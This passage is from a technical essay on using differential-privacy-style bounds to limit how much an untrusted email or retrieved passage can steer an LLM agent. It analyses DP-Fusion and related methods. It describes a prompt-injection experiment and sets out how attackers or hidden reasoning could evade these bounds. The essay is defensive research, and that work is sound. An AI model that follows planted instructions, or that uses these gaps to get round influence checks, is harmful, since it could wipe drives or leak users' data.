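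That inequality requires suitable limits at every order, but PMixED enforces a limit at only one. For example, let ρ = 0.1 at order 2 and suppose the public model gives a token probability 10⁻⁶. One copy's blend can raise this to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and another's can lower it to 10⁻¹¹ without breaking the limit in either direction. The divergence from the first blend to the second is about 9.2, not 0.4. If these are the only two copies and both take part, removing the first changes the output by a divergence of about 7.8, above the theorem's bound of 0.22.

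DP-Fusion doesn't need the triangle-like inequality. If placeholders replace a group, the model run for that group sees only the public text, so its blend is simply the baseline. The other m − 1 blends stay the same because their runs never included the group. The two averages to compare are therefore

with the group: (1/m) · blend + ((m − 1)/m) · rest

without it: (1/m) · baseline + ((m − 1)/m) · rest

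The sum inside the Rényi formula is jointly convex, so averaging two pairs of distributions gives a sum no larger than the average of their separate sums. The "rest" is identical in both cases, so its sum is 1, while the sum for the blend and the baseline is at most e^((α−1)ρ). This gives the earlier formula with ρ in place of 4β in the exponent.

At order 2, 4β equals 2ρ, so the printed theorem is true but looser than necessary. With the corrected exponent, the reported range of 16 to 66 falls to about 13 to 23 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The conversion to (ε, δ) alone adds 11.5, which is most of the 13.

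This argument assumes that the software keeps a blend for every group, even when a group contains only placeholders. If it drops such a group and averages the remaining m − 1 blends, the problem with PMixED's proof returns, so a designer should fix m in advance.

The guarantee also covers only marked text. In the court cases that Thareja and colleagues used for their experiments, the best automatic tagger they tested missed 3.9% of people's names, so the theorem doesn't protect them. The inequality still holds if one group reveals something about another, but a reader could then infer hidden details.

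### Counting the influence actually used

The theorem's bound assumes that every token uses the full allowance, even when the email makes no difference. Software can instead compute the actual divergence at each step. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) does this for PMixED and adds a screening step. The system first blends in a small amount of private information, adds noise and compares the result with the public prediction. If the two are far apart, it draws the token from the public model alone. Together, these changes reduced the measured privacy loss by a factor of 16, and almost 100,000 predictions had a combined ε of about 5.25.

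However, the actual loss depends on the private data, so publishing it reveals something about that data. It is also known only after the system produces the output. Thareja and colleagues likewise found that DP-Fusion used less than its allowance on court documents, and suggest that a designer could choose a smaller theoretical ε. That may be reasonable for documents like those they tested, but an attacker would write an email that uses the whole allowance.

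*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) replaces differential privacy's guarantee with a limit on mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals on average when the private data come from a stated distribution. In a comparison with PMixED, its method predicted the next token correctly about 30.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% for its non-private ceiling and 24.4% for the public model. Protection against steering needs a guarantee that covers the worst case, and the paper acknowledges that differential privacy is stronger because it provides one.

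### Flattening the whole distribution

Two older methods limit influence without identifying which part of the context is sensitive. Thareja and colleagues compare DP-Fusion with both.

DP-Decoding mixes the model's prediction, with weight λ, with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each token's probability then lies between (1 − λ)/V and λ + (1 − λ)/V, so no change to the context can multiply it by more than 1 + λV/(1 − λ). Thareja and colleagues describe the exact guarantee for text in the context as an open question, since the original analysis covered only training data, but this bound provides one.

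The guarantee is weak for a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, ε is still about 8.6 per token, even though the software draws nine out of ten tokens uniformly at random. Flemings and colleagues report that DP-Decoding needs an ε of about 60 to be practical.

Flattening also makes rare actions more common. In the three-word example, a λ of 0.5 raises the probability of "delete" from 1% to 17% without the deletion email, and the probability with the email is 42%. The email now multiplies the probability by only 2.4, but the agent is much more dangerous when there is no email. DP-Fusion leaves the probabilities without the email unchanged.

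DP-Prompt clips the model's logits to a fixed range, then samples a token as usual. Changing the context can therefore move a logit by at most the width of the range, so the rule from the first section gives ε = 2 · width / temperature for each token.

With a width of 5 and a temperature of 1, ε is 10 per token. The most probable token can be at most e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the least probable, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 its probability is at most 0.3%, and the resulting text is garbled. A width of 50 allows readable text at low temperatures, but then ε is 100 per token and the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

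### Paraphrasing court cases

Thareja and colleagues tested these methods on 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. Human annotators had marked eight types of private information, such as names, dates and places, which made up about 16% of the characters. Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, a small open model, paraphrased each document in up to 900 tokens.

They measured perplexity on the original document, so a lower value means that the method retained more of the information needed to predict it.

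| Method | Perplexity | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Full document, no protection | 1.03 | no limit |
| Redacted document | 1.46 | 0 for the marked text |
| DP-Fusion, ρ = 0.01 | 1.459 | 16 |
| DP-Fusion, ρ = 0.10 | 1.426 | 66 |
| DP-Decoding, λ = 0.9 | 3.97 | 8,259 |
| DP-Prompt, width 50, temperature 1.75 | 8.44 | 107,985 |

Thareja and colleagues emphasize that DP-Fusion has about one-sixth of DP-Prompt's perplexity, but redacting the marked text gives almost the same advantage and removes all of that text's influence. DP-Decoding and DP-Prompt also have a harder task, because they try to protect the whole document without using the annotators' marks. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees aren't directly comparable.

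Redaction is a better comparison for DP-Fusion because both rely on the same marked text. At ρ = 0.01, their perplexities are practically equal. At ρ = 0.10, DP-Fusion closes only about 8% of the perplexity gap between the redacted and full documents.

A second measure gave a similar result. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of paraphrases and chose the one that kept more information from the original. It chose DP-Fusion over redaction 45% of the time at ρ = 0.01 and 56% at ρ = 0.10. It chose DP-Fusion over paraphrases made from the full document only 4% and 7% of the time, respectively.

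Part of the reason is that the court documents contain little marked text, so redaction doesn't remove much. Averaging also dilutes what DP-Fusion keeps. With eight groups, a name affects only one of the eight blends, so even if that blend's λ is 1, seven-eighths of the final distribution comes from runs that didn't include the name. Thareja and colleagues therefore also tested a version that puts all the marked text into one group. This requires only two model runs per token, but each token's ε is larger.

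A test of the one-group version of DP-Fusion covered 181 medical case reports, in which private information made up 56% of the characters. The test used embeddings to score how close each paraphrase's meaning was to the original, with 1 as the highest score. DP-Fusion scored 0.500 at ρ = 0.01, 0.635 at ρ = 5 and 0.830 at ρ = 10. Redaction scored 0.497, and paraphrases of the full reports scored 0.840.

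DP-Fusion can preserve much more than redaction when the marked text matters, but in this test the large gains came at limits of 5 or 10 per token. Over a few hundred tokens, these limits add up to an ε in the thousands. Attempts to recover the hidden details still succeeded much less often at ρ = 10 than with the full reports, but the theorem doesn't explain that protection.

### Hidden instructions in retrieved passages

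Thareja and colleagues also tested DP-Fusion as a defense against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads as data. They took 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions with supporting passages, and tested each question with ten different instructions, planted one at a time in a retrieved passage, for 1,000 combinations. Each instruction was a command to Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct to begin its answer with a particular phrase, formatted like the operator's own instructions. An attack succeeded if the model repeated the phrase word for word.

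The baseline was the model's prediction with the poisoned passage removed. DP-Fusion blended it with the prediction from the full context, using a single group. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 51.2% of cases. The next table compares the results under DP-Fusion with ceilings implied by the limits. Each ceiling is the highest probability to which the poisoned passage could raise a token at one step, given one of two possible baseline probabilities.

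| Limit ρ per token | Attack success | Ceiling, baseline 10⁻⁶ | Ceiling, baseline 0.01 | Total ε after 100 tokens, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0013 | 0.14 | 107 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.012 | 1 | 507 |
| 10 | 12.8% | 0.15 | 1 | 1,007 |
| 100 | 51.9% | 1 | 1 | 10,007 |

The attack also never succeeded at ρ = 0.001. Thareja and colleagues call the result at limits up to 1 "perfect security". At ρ = 100, the attack succeeded more often than without a defense. Chance is a simpler explanation for this than the one they suggest, that blending itself may have slightly weakened the model's safety training. A limit of 100 almost never restricts anything, and two sets of 1,000 runs with the same underlying success rate would often differ by one or two percentage points.

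The main text of the paper gives an attack success rate of at least 90% without the defense, but the mean in its detailed results is 51.2%. Only one of the ten phrases reached 90%, and the least successful reached 3%. The defense was therefore tested against a weaker attack than the main text suggests.

The experiment also gave the defense the identity of the poisoned passage, which a real system wouldn't have. Anyone with that information could stop the attack without DP-Fusion by deleting the passage. Thareja and colleagues propose that an operator who doesn't know which passage is poisoned could make every retrieved passage its own group. This would dilute an attack, since with ten passages each blend has a weight of one-tenth. But as with separate calls for separate examples, the model couldn't combine facts from different passages, which many HotPotQA questions require. The experiment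 didn't test this arrangement or report whether the defended model still answered the questions correctly.

### Why rare phrases disappear

For a token with baseline probability q, the order-2 formula from the section on distances gives a ceiling of

q + √((e^ρ − 1) · q(1 − q))

At ρ = 1, the probability of a token with a baseline of one in a million can rise to at most about 0.0013 at each step. An unusual phrase is even harder to produce because it needs several tokens in a row.

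For example, suppose a phrase has three tokens with baseline probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 0.01 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. At ρ = 1, their ceilings are 0.0013, 0.14 and 0.49. Multiplying these gives a ceiling of about one in 11,000 on the probability that an answer begins with the phrase, so it would not be surprising to see no successes in 1,000 trials.

At ρ = 10, the ceiling for the first token is 0.15 and the other two are effectively unlimited, so the answer could begin with the phrase up to 15% of the time. The real baseline probabilities are unknown, but differences between them could explain why some phrases were much easier to block than others. Two phrases each succeeded in 61% of undefended cases, but at ρ = 10 one succeeded in 3% and the other in 51%.

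### Why no successful attacks is not a guarantee

A success rate of 0% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, even for the same kind of attack. More importantly, the formal guarantee at ρ = 1 rules out almost nothing. Rényi limits add up over tokens, so after 100 tokens the total is 100 before the conversion to (ε, δ). With an ε above 100, an event could go from practically impossible to certain.

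The per-token ceiling is more informative, but it also weakens as the text gets longer. If a passage raised a token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 0.0013 at every step, the token would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tokens. This wouldn't matter much if the attack only worked at the start of an answer, but an agent may have many opportunities to begin a harmful command.

The experiment's attacks were also poorly suited to overcoming this defense. The attackers didn't adapt their instructions to DP-Fusion, and an attack succeeded only if the model produced an exact phrase that it would rarely write on its own. An attacker who knew about the defense could choose an action that already had a moderate probability. If an agent starts a deletion command in 1% of baseline runs, one step at ρ = 1 can raise that to 14%. The attacker might also be satisfied with a paraphrase or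 a subtly wrong answer, neither of which would count as a success in this test.

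## How does the bound grow over a long rollout?

An agent that reads an email at its first step may keep it in context for hundreds of later actions. The email can influence each token the agent writes during those actions, so a limit on its influence over a single token isn't enough to assess the risk of a whole rollout. Composition rules convert these per-token limits into a limit on the email's influence over everything the agent does.

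Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and writes 200 tokens at each one, or 10,000 tokens in total, with the same email in its context throughout. Without the email, it would wipe a shared drive in one rollout out of a million. How far can the email raise that probability?

### Basic composition

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the email can change each token's probability by at most a factor of e^ε, it can change the probability of an n-token text by at most a factor of e^(nε). *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that the ε values of the separate outputs add up, and so do the δ values.

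Replies from websites and mail servers add nothing to this total. Given everything the agent has done so far, a reply has the same probability with and without the email, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. This assumes that the email affects the environment only through the agent's actions.

With ε = 0.01, the email can change no token's probability by more than about 1%. But over 10,000 tokens the total ε is 100, and e^100 is so large that the bound no longer limits the probability that the agent wipes the drive. The δ values also add up, so 0.001 per token becomes 10, which gives no limit because probabilities can't exceed 1. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁶, the designer would need a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ per token.

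### Advanced composition

Basic composition covers the case where every token's ratio reaches its maximum in the same direction, which is very unlikely in a long rollout. An email that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable, and the agent will sometimes draw those too. The logarithms of the ratios therefore partly cancel.

Advanced composition takes advantage of this. For n outputs that each have a bound of ε with δ = 0, the total is

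ε_total = n·ε(e^ε − 1) + ε·√(2n·ln(1/δ))

for any δ above zero that the designer chooses. The first term limits the average drift of the log ratio, and the second covers chance fluctuations around it. For the 10,000 tokens, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are about 1.0 and 5.3, so the total is 6.3 instead of 100. The probability of wiping the drive is then at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

Comparing this with coin tosses shows how close it is to the true worst case. Rogers and colleagues use a result by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, who proved that a program could imitate any output with a bound of ε by tossing one biased coin and processing the result. The coin lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when the item is present and 1/(1 + e^ε) when it is absent. For ε = 0.01, these are 0.5025 and 0.4975.

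In 10,000 tosses, we expect 5,025 heads with the email and 4,975 without it, and the standard deviation is 50 in both cases. Over the whole rollout, the email therefore shifts the expected number of heads by one standard deviation. Without the email, the count has a one-in-a-million chance of being at least 4.75 standard deviations above average. With the email, that threshold is only 3.75 standard deviations above average, and the chance of reaching it is about 9 × 10⁻⁵. Advanced composition overstates the ceiling by a factor of about six.

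The next table repeats both calculations for other limits per token.

| ε per token | Basic total | Advanced total, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Ceiling from the advanced total | Ceiling from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.54 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.03 | 300 | 25 | none | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 158 | none | practically 1 |

At ε = 0.1, the email can shift the count by ten standard deviations, so better accounting wouldn't make the guarantee useful. The shift is about ε·√n standard deviations, so keeping the same protection over a rollout four times as long requires halving the ε per token.

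Advanced composition helps much less with short texts than with long ones. Private PoEtry (Romijnders and colleagues) uses it to calculate the ε allowed for each token of a longer answer. With a total ε of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, each token of a 50-token answer gets about 0.095, compared with 0.08 under basic composition. For a 10,000-token answer, each token gets 0.0067 under advanced composition and 0.0004 under basic composition.

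### Adding Rényi and KL divergences

The KL divergence for a whole text equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so if the divergence at every token is at most 0.001, the total for 10,000 tokens is at most 10.

Mironov's rule for Rényi divergence is that limits of the same order α add up. For two tokens x and y, the sum inside the Rényi formula is

Σ_x Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^α · [ Σ_y Q(y|x) · (P(y|x)/Q(y|x))^α ]

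If the second token has a limit of ρ₂ whatever the first token was, the part in brackets is at most e^((α−1)ρ₂), and the rest is at most e^((α−1)ρ₁). Taking the logarithm of their product and dividing by α − 1 gives ρ₁ + ρ₂.

The rule works well for many small influences. By a standard result, an output with a bound of ε and δ = 0 has a Rényi divergence of at most αε²/2. For ε = 0.01 and order 5, this is 0.00025 per token and 2.5 for the rollout. Mironov's inequality for events then gives

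(e^2.5 × 10⁻⁶)^(4/5) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

as the ceiling on wiping the drive. This is close to the coin-toss result and doesn't require a δ.

The KL divergence of the same rollout is at most 0.5, but a designer who knew only this bound could not rule out a 5% chance that the agent will wipe the drive. The order-2 limits in DP-Fusion would also help little here, since even ρ = 0.01 per token adds up to 100 over the rollout.

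### When later steps depend on earlier ones

An agent chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. The composition rules still apply because the limit on each token holds whatever came before it. Rogers and colleagues describe the rules as a game against an adversary who sees all previous outputs before choosing the next algorithm and the next pair of neighbouring datasets. For an agent, the adversary might run a website and tailor each page to the agent's earlier requests. The pages can't weaken the bound on the email, though each page is also a context item with its own influence.

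However, the adversary can't choose the number of rounds or the ε for each one, because the usual rules require the designer to fix both in advance. This is awkward for an agent, which may finish in 10 steps or 500. The designer may also want to allow more influence at some tokens than at others, depending on how the task is going.

Rogers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps querying a dataset until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. The program could run for any length of time, so no finite ε set in advance covers it.

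Rogers and colleagues show that the advanced composition formula doesn't always give a valid bound if the token count is taken after the agent finishes. The formula's fluctuation term is reliable for a length fixed beforehand, but a process that can stop at any time has many chances to stop just when the log ratio happens to be unusually high. The basic total remains valid because it assumes the worst case at every token.

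### Stopping or tracking a run

Rogers and colleagues propose two tools for runs whose length and limits aren't known in advance. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget (ε, δ) and signals after each output whether the run may continue. Except with probability δ, it signals a halt before the total influence can exceed the budget. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead reports a running upper limit on the total influence. With probability 1 − δ, all of its reports are valid.

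With basic composition, adding up the ε values gives both a valid filter and a valid odometer. With advanced composition, Rogers and colleagues obtained a filter whose budget grows at the usual rate but with larger constants. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes give a looser bound than a filter, by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) removed the filter's disadvantage by showing that a run with adaptively chosen limits can have the same guarantee as advanced composition, including the constants, if the designer fixes the target in advance. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, notes that Feldman and Zrnic have also developed filters and odometers for Rényi divergence. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) continues the study of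 how much adaptivity weakens the guarantee.

For the office agent, a filter could start with a budget of ε = 6.3 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and check before each token whether that token's limit still fits. In advanced composition, the sum of the squared ε values replaces nε², so large influences use up disproportionately more of the budget. A token with ε = 0.5, whose probability the email can raise by up to 65%, uses roughly as much as 2,500 tokens with ε = 0.01.

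The agent can keep working after the filter signals a halt. Rogers and colleagues point out that halting is equivalent to setting ε to zero in every later round. The software can do this by replacing the email with its placeholder. The agent's earlier text may still quote the email, but the budget already accounts for that text, so the post-processing property covers its later use.

### What should count against the budget?

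Many agents write hidden reasoning before they act. If 180 of the 200 tokens at each step are reasoning and 20 express the action, counting only the action tokens would reduce the count from 10,000 to 1,000. With ε = 0.01 per token, the total bound from advanced composition would fall from 6.3 to 1.8.

This saving isn't valid if the reasoning can use the email without limit. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning, "The email asks me to wipe the drive, so I will do that." When the software then compares the next-token probabilities with the email and with the placeholder, both contexts contain this sentence. Wiping the drive is likely in both, so the measured influence is close to zero, even though the agent got the idea from the email.

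A sound rule is to count everything from a step that a later step can use, a log file records or an outsider can read. This includes search queries, because the search company sees them. If the software deletes the reasoning, only the action needs a bound, but that bound has to cover the whole procedure that produced the action.

By post-processing, the distance between the two distributions of actions can't exceed the distance between the two distributions of reasoning and actions together. It may be much smaller, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same action. But calculating the distance between the action distributions exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning. Vyas and colleagues had a similar problem with an image model that produces each picture through a series of intermediate images. They could calculate a bound only for the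 whole series, which they suggest is partly why the bound was so large.

Choosing each finished action by noisy vote avoids counting every token. Each model call reasons for as long as it needs and proposes one action, and the software deletes the reasoning before counting the votes. The rollout then has 50 outputs to count instead of 10,000, and one private example still affects at most one vote. With ε = 0.1 for each output, the total is 5 under basic composition and 4.2 under advanced composition, compared with 1,000 and 158 when every token is counted.

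The vote needs many calls to work well at ε = 0.1. Suppose there are 20 possible actions, and 90 of 100 calls vote to reply while 10 vote to archive. The exponential mechanism then chooses to reply only 82% of the time. With 200 calls split in the same proportions, this rises to 99.7%, but a 50-step rollout then requires 10,000 separate lines of reasoning. Even with 200 calls, each action that receives no votes still has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being chosen at every step, so the list of possible actions should exclude destructive ones such as wiping the drive.

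### One coin for the whole rollout

Voting doesn't help with a single email, but a coin toss can bound that email's influence over a rollout of any length. Before the agent starts, the software tosses a coin that lands heads with probability λ. If it lands heads, the agent carries out the whole rollout with the email, and otherwise with the placeholder.

Write R for the distribution of rollouts with the email and B for the baseline. The scheme's distribution is λR + (1 − λ)B, so for any event S, the email raises the probability by

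λR(S) + (1 − λ)B(S) − B(S) = λ(R(S) − B(S)) ≤ λ

Total variation is therefore at most λ, however long the rollout is. The proof doesn't use the model's probabilities, so the scheme works with hidden reasoning and with models available only through an API. The scheme also limits how much an event's probability can fall, since every event keeps at least 1 − λ times its baseline probability. If λ = 0.1, an email can't reduce how often the agent asks for confirmation by more than a tenth.

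If the email raises the chance of completing a task from 40% to 90%, the scheme with λ = 0.1 raises it only to 45%, a tenth of the improvement. An email that always makes the agent wipe the drive still does so in a tenth of rollouts. To reduce that rate to the ceiling of 9 × 10⁻⁵ from the coin-toss calculation, the agent could read only about one email in 11,000.

Some of this loss is unavoidable under any limit on total variation. If the task requires an account number that the agent could never produce without the email, the agent's baseline probability of completing the task is zero. Any scheme that limits total variation from the baseline to λ can therefore complete the task with probability at most λ.

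The software tosses the coin once per rollout. Blending the two distributions with a fixed weight λ at every token would be the same as tossing a new coin for every token. With λ = 0.01, at least one of 10,000 tokens would then almost certainly come from the full-context distribution, whereas the one-coin scheme uses the email in only 1% of rollouts. The one-coin scheme is therefore safer when a single token can do the damage. Tossing a new coin for every token can be safer when the damage takes a command of five tokens that are all practically impossible without the email. The probability that all five come from the full-context distribution is 10⁻¹⁰ at any given point in the text, or at most about 10⁻⁶ over the whole rollout.

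The software must also store the result of the toss with the email. If it tosses again each time the agent works on the same email, an attacker only has to wait for heads. With λ = 0.01, the chance of at least one heads in 100 rollouts is 63%.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

The one-coin scheme treats all rollouts alike. Another scheme could check the finished output and reject it if it depends too much on the item. Vyas and colleagues developed this idea for copyright, where the item is a protected work in a model's training data.

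Near access-freeness compares a model with a safe model that never had access to a given protected work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits. If the divergence is max-divergence, any event is at most 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe model. Near access-freeness limits only increases in the probability of outputs, so the parameters may contain the whole work, whereas differential privacy for training data would restrict the learned parameters.

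Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. Call the two output distributions q₁ and q₂. The final model uses

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z, it exceeds neither by more than a factor of 1/Z. And Z equals one minus the total variation between q₁ and q₂. In one example, each model recites its own memorized work half the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary text as the other. Taking the minimum removes both works, and k is only 1 bit.

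For long texts, q₁ and q₂ may hardly overlap, which makes k very large. Vyas and colleagues therefore applied the rule one token at a time in their language experiment. For models with 350 million parameters, the average bound was 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of the average token's 3.2 bits of uncertainty. They give a rough argument that this is enough, assuming that actual texts stay close to these averages. Over a passage of 200 tokens, the bound grows to about 46 bits, but the safe model would produce that exact passage by chance with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴⁵. Raising that probability by a factor of 2⁴⁶, the most the bound allows, still leaves it at about 2⁻⁵⁹⁹.

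This argument doesn't carry over to an agent's harmful actions. Wiping a drive takes one short command, and its baseline probability of one in a million, or about 2⁻²⁰, doesn't shrink as the rollout gets longer. At 0.228 bits per token, the bound would allow the command with certainty after 88 tokens. Even for copyright, a short protected passage in a long document raises the same difficulty, and Vyas and colleagues suggest measuring subsequences in such cases. (Critics have also constructed a case in which a model meets the definition and still copies.)

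Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that checks complete outputs. It draws an output y from the ordinary model p, accepts it if log₂(p(y)/q(y)) is at most k for every safe model q, and redraws otherwise. If a fraction ν of outputs pass, the final bound is k + log₂(1/ν) bits. They tested this on small images, adding two pictures to the training data to stand in for protected works. With a threshold of 500 bits, the method rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the resulting model was a copy. The final bound was about 501 bits, while they estimate that a safe model would produce a given image exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

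An agent that can rehearse a rollout before carrying it out could use a similar check. Suppose the threshold is 4 bits and 80% of rollouts with the email pass. The probability of wiping the drive can then rise by a factor of at most 2⁴/0.8 = 20. But an attacker could write an email that makes nearly all rollouts fail, so the pass rate ν has no guaranteed minimum.

The software can fix this by running the agent once with the placeholder if the first rollout fails the check, and using the result without checking it. Accepted rollouts contribute at most 2⁴ = 16 times the baseline probability of any event, and the replacements add at most the baseline probability itself, so no event can become more than 17 times as likely, whatever the email contains and however long the rollout is. But a useful email may change so many tokens that most of its rollouts fail, and then the agent rarely gets to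 use it.

### Spending one budget over a whole text

Checking each token as the agent writes it avoids discarding whole rollouts. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this for copyright protection, with a budget that covers the entire text. It combines a "risky" model, which may have memorized protected books, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

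At each token, the software finds the distribution closest to the risky model's that has a KL divergence of at most a certain limit from the safe model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

p(y) ∝ safe(y)^(1−w) · risky(y)^w

The software uses the largest w between 0 and 1 that stays within the limit.

The limit changes from token to token. If K is the total budget and T the maximum number of tokens, then K/T becomes available with each new token, and whatever the software doesn't spend remains available later. The limit for token t is

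max(0, t·K/T − amount spent so far − prefix debt)

The prefix debt makes the method more conservative when the prompt looks like the start of a memorized text. For each prompt token, the software computes the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, then averages the five ratios that most favor the risky model. In the made-up example below, K/T is 0.5 and the debt is 1.2.

| Token | Available so far | Spent earlier | Limit for this token | Spent on this token |
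|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first two tokens come from the safe model alone. Tokens 3 and 4 use little of their limits, which leaves more for token 5. The amount used never exceeds the amount available, so the total for the whole text stays within K.

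He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They compared settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma 1.8B, a small model they trained themselves, as the safe one, the best results were:

| Method | Supported claims in biographies | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
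| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, which takes common words from the small model | 44% | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |

Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. Across all six pairs of models, between 48% and 56% of claims had support. Saving unused budget gave better results than a fixed limit per token. It also did better than following the risky model until the budget ran out, which is unsurprising because copying tended to begin early in the text.

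Even the smallest budget allowed 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 20 nats in total, which is more than the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain. He and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't certify that copyright risk is minimal. They also exclude cases where the prompt contains the protected text.

A designer could still adapt the method to an email by running the same model twice, once with the full context in place of the risky model and once with the placeholder context in place of the safe one. He and colleagues provide a version for max-divergence, which would suit rare harmful actions better. It caps each token's probability at e^limit times its safe probability, then scales up the probabilities of tokens below their caps until the total is 1.

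In the three-word example used for DP-Fusion, the deletion email changed the probabilities of "archive", "reply" and "delete" from 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. If no probability may more than double, the new method gives 0.40, 0.58 and 0.02. Blending under the same rule would need a mixing weight of about 0.02 and would leave "archive" at 0.69. The new method lets through much more of the email's effect on harmless words, but it also doubles the probability of "reply", which the email itself raised only from 0.29 to 0.30.

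For the 10,000-token rollout, a total max-divergence budget of K = 5 keeps the probability of wiping the drive below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, with δ = 0. This ceiling is similar to the one with ε = 0.01 per token. However, the per-token limit prevents the email from changing any token's probability by more than 1%, while the total budget allows it to double the probabilities of seven tokens, perhaps at the few points where the agent chooses a file or a recipient.

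The allocation rule would need to change for this purpose. Spreading K = 5 evenly allows only 0.0005 per token, so the agent would have to write nearly 1,400 tokens before the email could double a single probability. The proof requires only that the total used stays within K, so the designer could release 0.1 at each of the 50 steps or make all of K available from the start.

How much of the budget is used depends on the email, but the guarantee still holds because the software compares every possible email with the same baseline. An attacker also can't get around the limit by saving the budget, because the ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ already covers an email that changes nothing for 49 steps and then uses the whole budget on one command.

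## What does the bound leave uncovered when an agent acts in a real environment?

The bound limits only the outputs an agent produces under it. But an agent also saves files, searches archives and hands work to other programs, and an item in the context, such as an email, can affect the agent's behavior through any of these.

### One email in the agent's loop

Suppose the office agent reads a supplier's email under a total bound of ε = 1 and writes the note "Supplier wants the old price list removed." By post-processing, the agent can use this note for months without adding to the email's influence. The bound holds even if the agent acts on the note every time, because it limits how often the agent writes such a note. If the agent would write it in 1% of runs without the email, it can write it in at most 2.7% of runs with the email.

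Other things can happen to the same email:

| Event | Does the bound of ε = 1 still hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent opens the email again | Only if the new outputs count against the same budget |
| A colleague's message quotes the email | Only for the original, unless the software treats the quotation as part of the same item |
| The supplier sends five such emails | For each one alone, but the group rule gives ε = 5 for all of them |
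| The email changes what a search returns | Only if the search is also under the bound |
| The software saves the full text to memory | Only if the marking and the budget carry over to later sessions |
| The agent forwards the email to another agent | Only if that agent also applies the bound |
| The marking software misses the email | No |

Memory is risky because text stored there may outlast the budget that limits its influence. If each session allows a factor of e and the software resets the budget at the start of each one, seven sessions with the same email allow a total factor of e⁷ ≈ 1,100, which is enough to make a one-in-a-thousand event certain.

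An instruction's influence can also go undetected when the context contains more than one copy of it. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 30% of runs if its context contains a certain instruction at least once, and in 1% of runs otherwise. Two emails contain the instruction, but the software has marked only the first. When the software replaces that email with a placeholder, the second copy remains and the agent still deletes the file in 30% of runs. The first email therefore appears to have no influence, and the software lets it through unchanged. This also happens if the second copy is in a trusted colleague's reply.

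A search can hide an email's influence in a similar way. If the email is in the archive that the agent searches, it may push a useful document out of the results before the model reads anything. If the email is replaced with a placeholder only in the model's context, both versions still contain the altered results, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect. If the email contains a link, the bound limits how much the email can raise the chance that the agent opens it, but doesn't cover the linked page, which is a second item, perhaps by the same author.

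When several agents work in sequence, a later agent that opens the email itself needs its own bound, because post-processing requires that later agents have no direct access to the original. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption. It studies a pipeline in which each agent holds some private information and passes its output to the next, and it assumes that later agents never access an earlier agent's private information directly.

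The paper measures leakage by mutual information, and argues that limiting each agent's leakage separately doesn't limit the leakage of the whole system. Suppose one agent outputs a random bit, and a second agent has access to a patient's diabetes diagnosis. The second agent copies the bit if the patient doesn't have diabetes and flips it if they do. Each output alone is a fair coin toss and has no mutual information with the diagnosis, but anyone who sees both can work out the diagnosis. The composition rules in the previous section don't have this problem, because they require each output to satisfy its bound given all the earlier ones. Given the first bit, the diagnosis determines the second, so the second output can't satisfy the bound for any finite ε.

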